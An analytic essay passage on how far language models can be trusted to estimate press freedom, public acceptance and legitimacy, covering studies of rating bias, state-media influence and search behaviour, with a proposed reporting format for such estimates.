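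Language models can also give ratings that are too low. Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, asked six models to rate press freedom in 180 countries and compared the ratings with an index based on expert assessments. ChatGPT rated 97 percent of the countries as less free than the index did, and DeepSeek, the model closest to the index, underrated 71 percent. On a 100-point scale, the average shortfall ranged from about 6 points for DeepSeek to 17 for ChatGPT. Shortfalls tended to be largest for the freest countries.

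Loaiza and colleagues suggest that journalists in free countries can report every threat to the press, which leaves a lot of negative text for models to learn from. Part of the pattern may be statistical, because noisy ratings tend to be too low at the top of a scale and too high at the bottom, but that can't explain why the ratings were too low overall. Five of the six models also rated their home countries higher than their other ratings would predict, and DeepSeek put China almost 20 points above the index.

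The index measures expert opinion about press freedom, not public belief in legitimacy. But if models make the same errors with legitimacy, comparisons between countries could be badly wrong. Suppose 70 percent of people accept the courts in a free country and 50 percent do in a controlled one. If a model underestimates the first figure by 12 points and overestimates the second by 12, its estimates will be 58 and 62 percent, which puts the two countries in the wrong order.

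### What search adds

Search could correct an outdated or one-sided model, but only if it returns good sources. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave four older models articles to read before asking them which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. Articles from a country's state media moved the answers towards that country's claims, and those written in English for foreign readers generally had the strongest effect.

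The researchers also checked how often the models' English answers agreed with Wikipedia. Agreement fell in half of the tests with state media and rose in only an eighth of them. When the researchers gave the models state media from all the countries in a dispute, the answers became more consistent across languages but agreed least with Wikipedia. Consistency across languages therefore doesn't show that a model's answers are correct.

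Some languages have much less independent text to search. State media make up less than 1 percent of the English web pages that Li and colleagues examined, but 17.8 percent of the Uyghur ones and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian ones. These figures include outlets of any government, so the Uyghur pages could include some from Radio Free Asia, which the United States funds.

Chatbots also cite such outlets in practice. In FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), 57 percent of answers from three chatbots about the conflicts over Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan cited at least one outlet that FDD classed as state-aligned. FDD, an American advocacy think tank, used its own list of outlets, which included Al Jazeera. It counted citations but did not check whether they slanted the answers, though it found that the answers were often more balanced than the articles they cited.

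Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* reports a different result for Iran. It audited 1,152 answers that seven models gave on a single day in August 2026, mostly to questions in Persian. Only 7.6 percent of the answers sided with the Iranian state, and most of those followed questions worded in the state's own terms. Iran controls its media, but other governments pay for a great deal of news in Persian. When all seven models used the same search index, about a third of their citations were to outlets that foreign governments fund, such as BBC Persian and Radio Farda. Many of those outlets do serious journalism, but they don't represent Iranian public opinion either.

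The models sometimes skipped the search. Gemini's own search ran for 54 percent of the English questions but only 21 percent of the same questions in Persian. On a second attempt, 4 to 21 percent of questions got a different score, depending on the model and the search tool. A language model scored the answers, and the questions weren't about levels of public support. Even so, an analyst who turns on search and asks once can't assume that the answer is current or repeatable.

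### An AI system that relies on its own reading

These errors matter more if an AI system acts on its estimate. Suppose a relief agency's system has to apply for a permit in a country where two rival ministries claim the right to issue it. The system could estimate which ministry more people accept and apply there. Even a correct estimate would not establish which ministry has the right to issue the permit, but local acceptance could still affect whether the aid gets through.

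The system could produce its estimate in seconds, while a survey would take weeks, but the estimate may rest on old information. The models in the Harris study often repeated yesterday's figure, and a system that searches may find many articles about a crisis but no measurement of public opinion. Speed is most useful for detecting a dispute, such as when a court rejects a decree.

A language model can produce estimates for countries where no pollster can work. However, the state often controls most of the text in those countries, and without a survey nobody can tell how large the error in the estimates is.

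A model also draws on far more sources than any human analyst could read, but many of them repeat each other. If *n* sources have equal-sized errors, and *r* is the average correlation between those errors, averaging the sources is worth about as much as having this many independent ones:

independent sources = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

A thousand articles whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent articles, and seven models whose errors correlate at 0.8 provide about as much as 1.2 independent models. When the seven models in the Iran audit shared a search index, their average scores were within 0.08 points of each other on a 3-point scale, so agreement between them would have been weak confirmation.

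The strongest objection is that there is no independent check. If the relief agency's system picks the wrong ministry, the agency may never find out, because that ministry could issue the permit anyway. If the agency then publishes a report that most people accept that ministry, other models may later use the report as a source, which would feed the mistake back into the evidence. In the Iran audit, Claude cited Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a rival company's AI, four times.

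Relying on such estimates would also reward people who can shape the text. Suppose 44 percent of people accept the first ministry, 56 percent accept the second, and the system follows the majority. The first ministry needs to raise the estimate by just over 6 points to get the agency's business, and it can do that without persuading any citizens. The *Nature* paper reports no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models through training data, but predicts that they will. Governments already produce this text for human readers, so aiming some of it at models would cost them little extra.

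People can manipulate surveys too, and a government can ban them. An AI system that ignored public acceptance would also make mistakes, such as following a decree that nobody obeys. It therefore makes sense for a system to use its estimate of public acceptance to notice that people dispute an authority and to alert someone. Using the estimate to decide whose orders to follow is much harder to defend, because the party with the most to gain may have written much of the evidence.

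### What a defensible reading would report

A bare figure such as "57 percent accept the court" hides almost everything a reader needs to judge it. A more useful report might look like this invented one:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the court have the right to settle disputed elections? |
| Latest human evidence | Survey of 1,500 adults 14 months ago: 62% said yes |
| Method | Direct question to three models from two countries, in two languages, ten times each |
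| Search | Ran for 41 of 60 answers |
| Sources | 34 articles, of which 19 repeat one news agency's report |
| Models' estimates | 48% to 66%, with a median of 57% |
| Error in past tests | At most 12 points in 18 of 20 surveys |
| Reported range | 45% to 69% |

The reported range is based on past errors rather than the spread of the models' answers, because models that share a bias can agree closely and all be wrong. To measure those errors, researchers would ask the models for the results of surveys published after training ended, with search turned off or limited to pages published before the results. The range is reliable only for cases similar to those used to measure the errors. Countries with many published surveys tend to be freer than those without, so an error of 12 points in Germany is a poor guide to the error in Turkmenistan.

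Synthetic respondents need the same kind of check for each group an analyst wants to describe. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* proposes that companies using synthetic consumers trust the results, correct them or abandon them, depending on what human evidence they have. For legitimacy, a recent and honest survey of the same population might justify a correction, as with the combined estimates in the previous section.

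An analyst should give no figure if there is no such survey, if fear has probably distorted the only one, if most of the sources trace back to one side of the dispute, or if the answers in English and the local language differ widely and nobody can explain why. If a court annulled an election yesterday, the analyst can give last year's survey result and say that nothing is yet known about the public's reaction. In the relief agency's case, the system should report to a human that it can't determine which ministry people accept, and leave the decision to that person.
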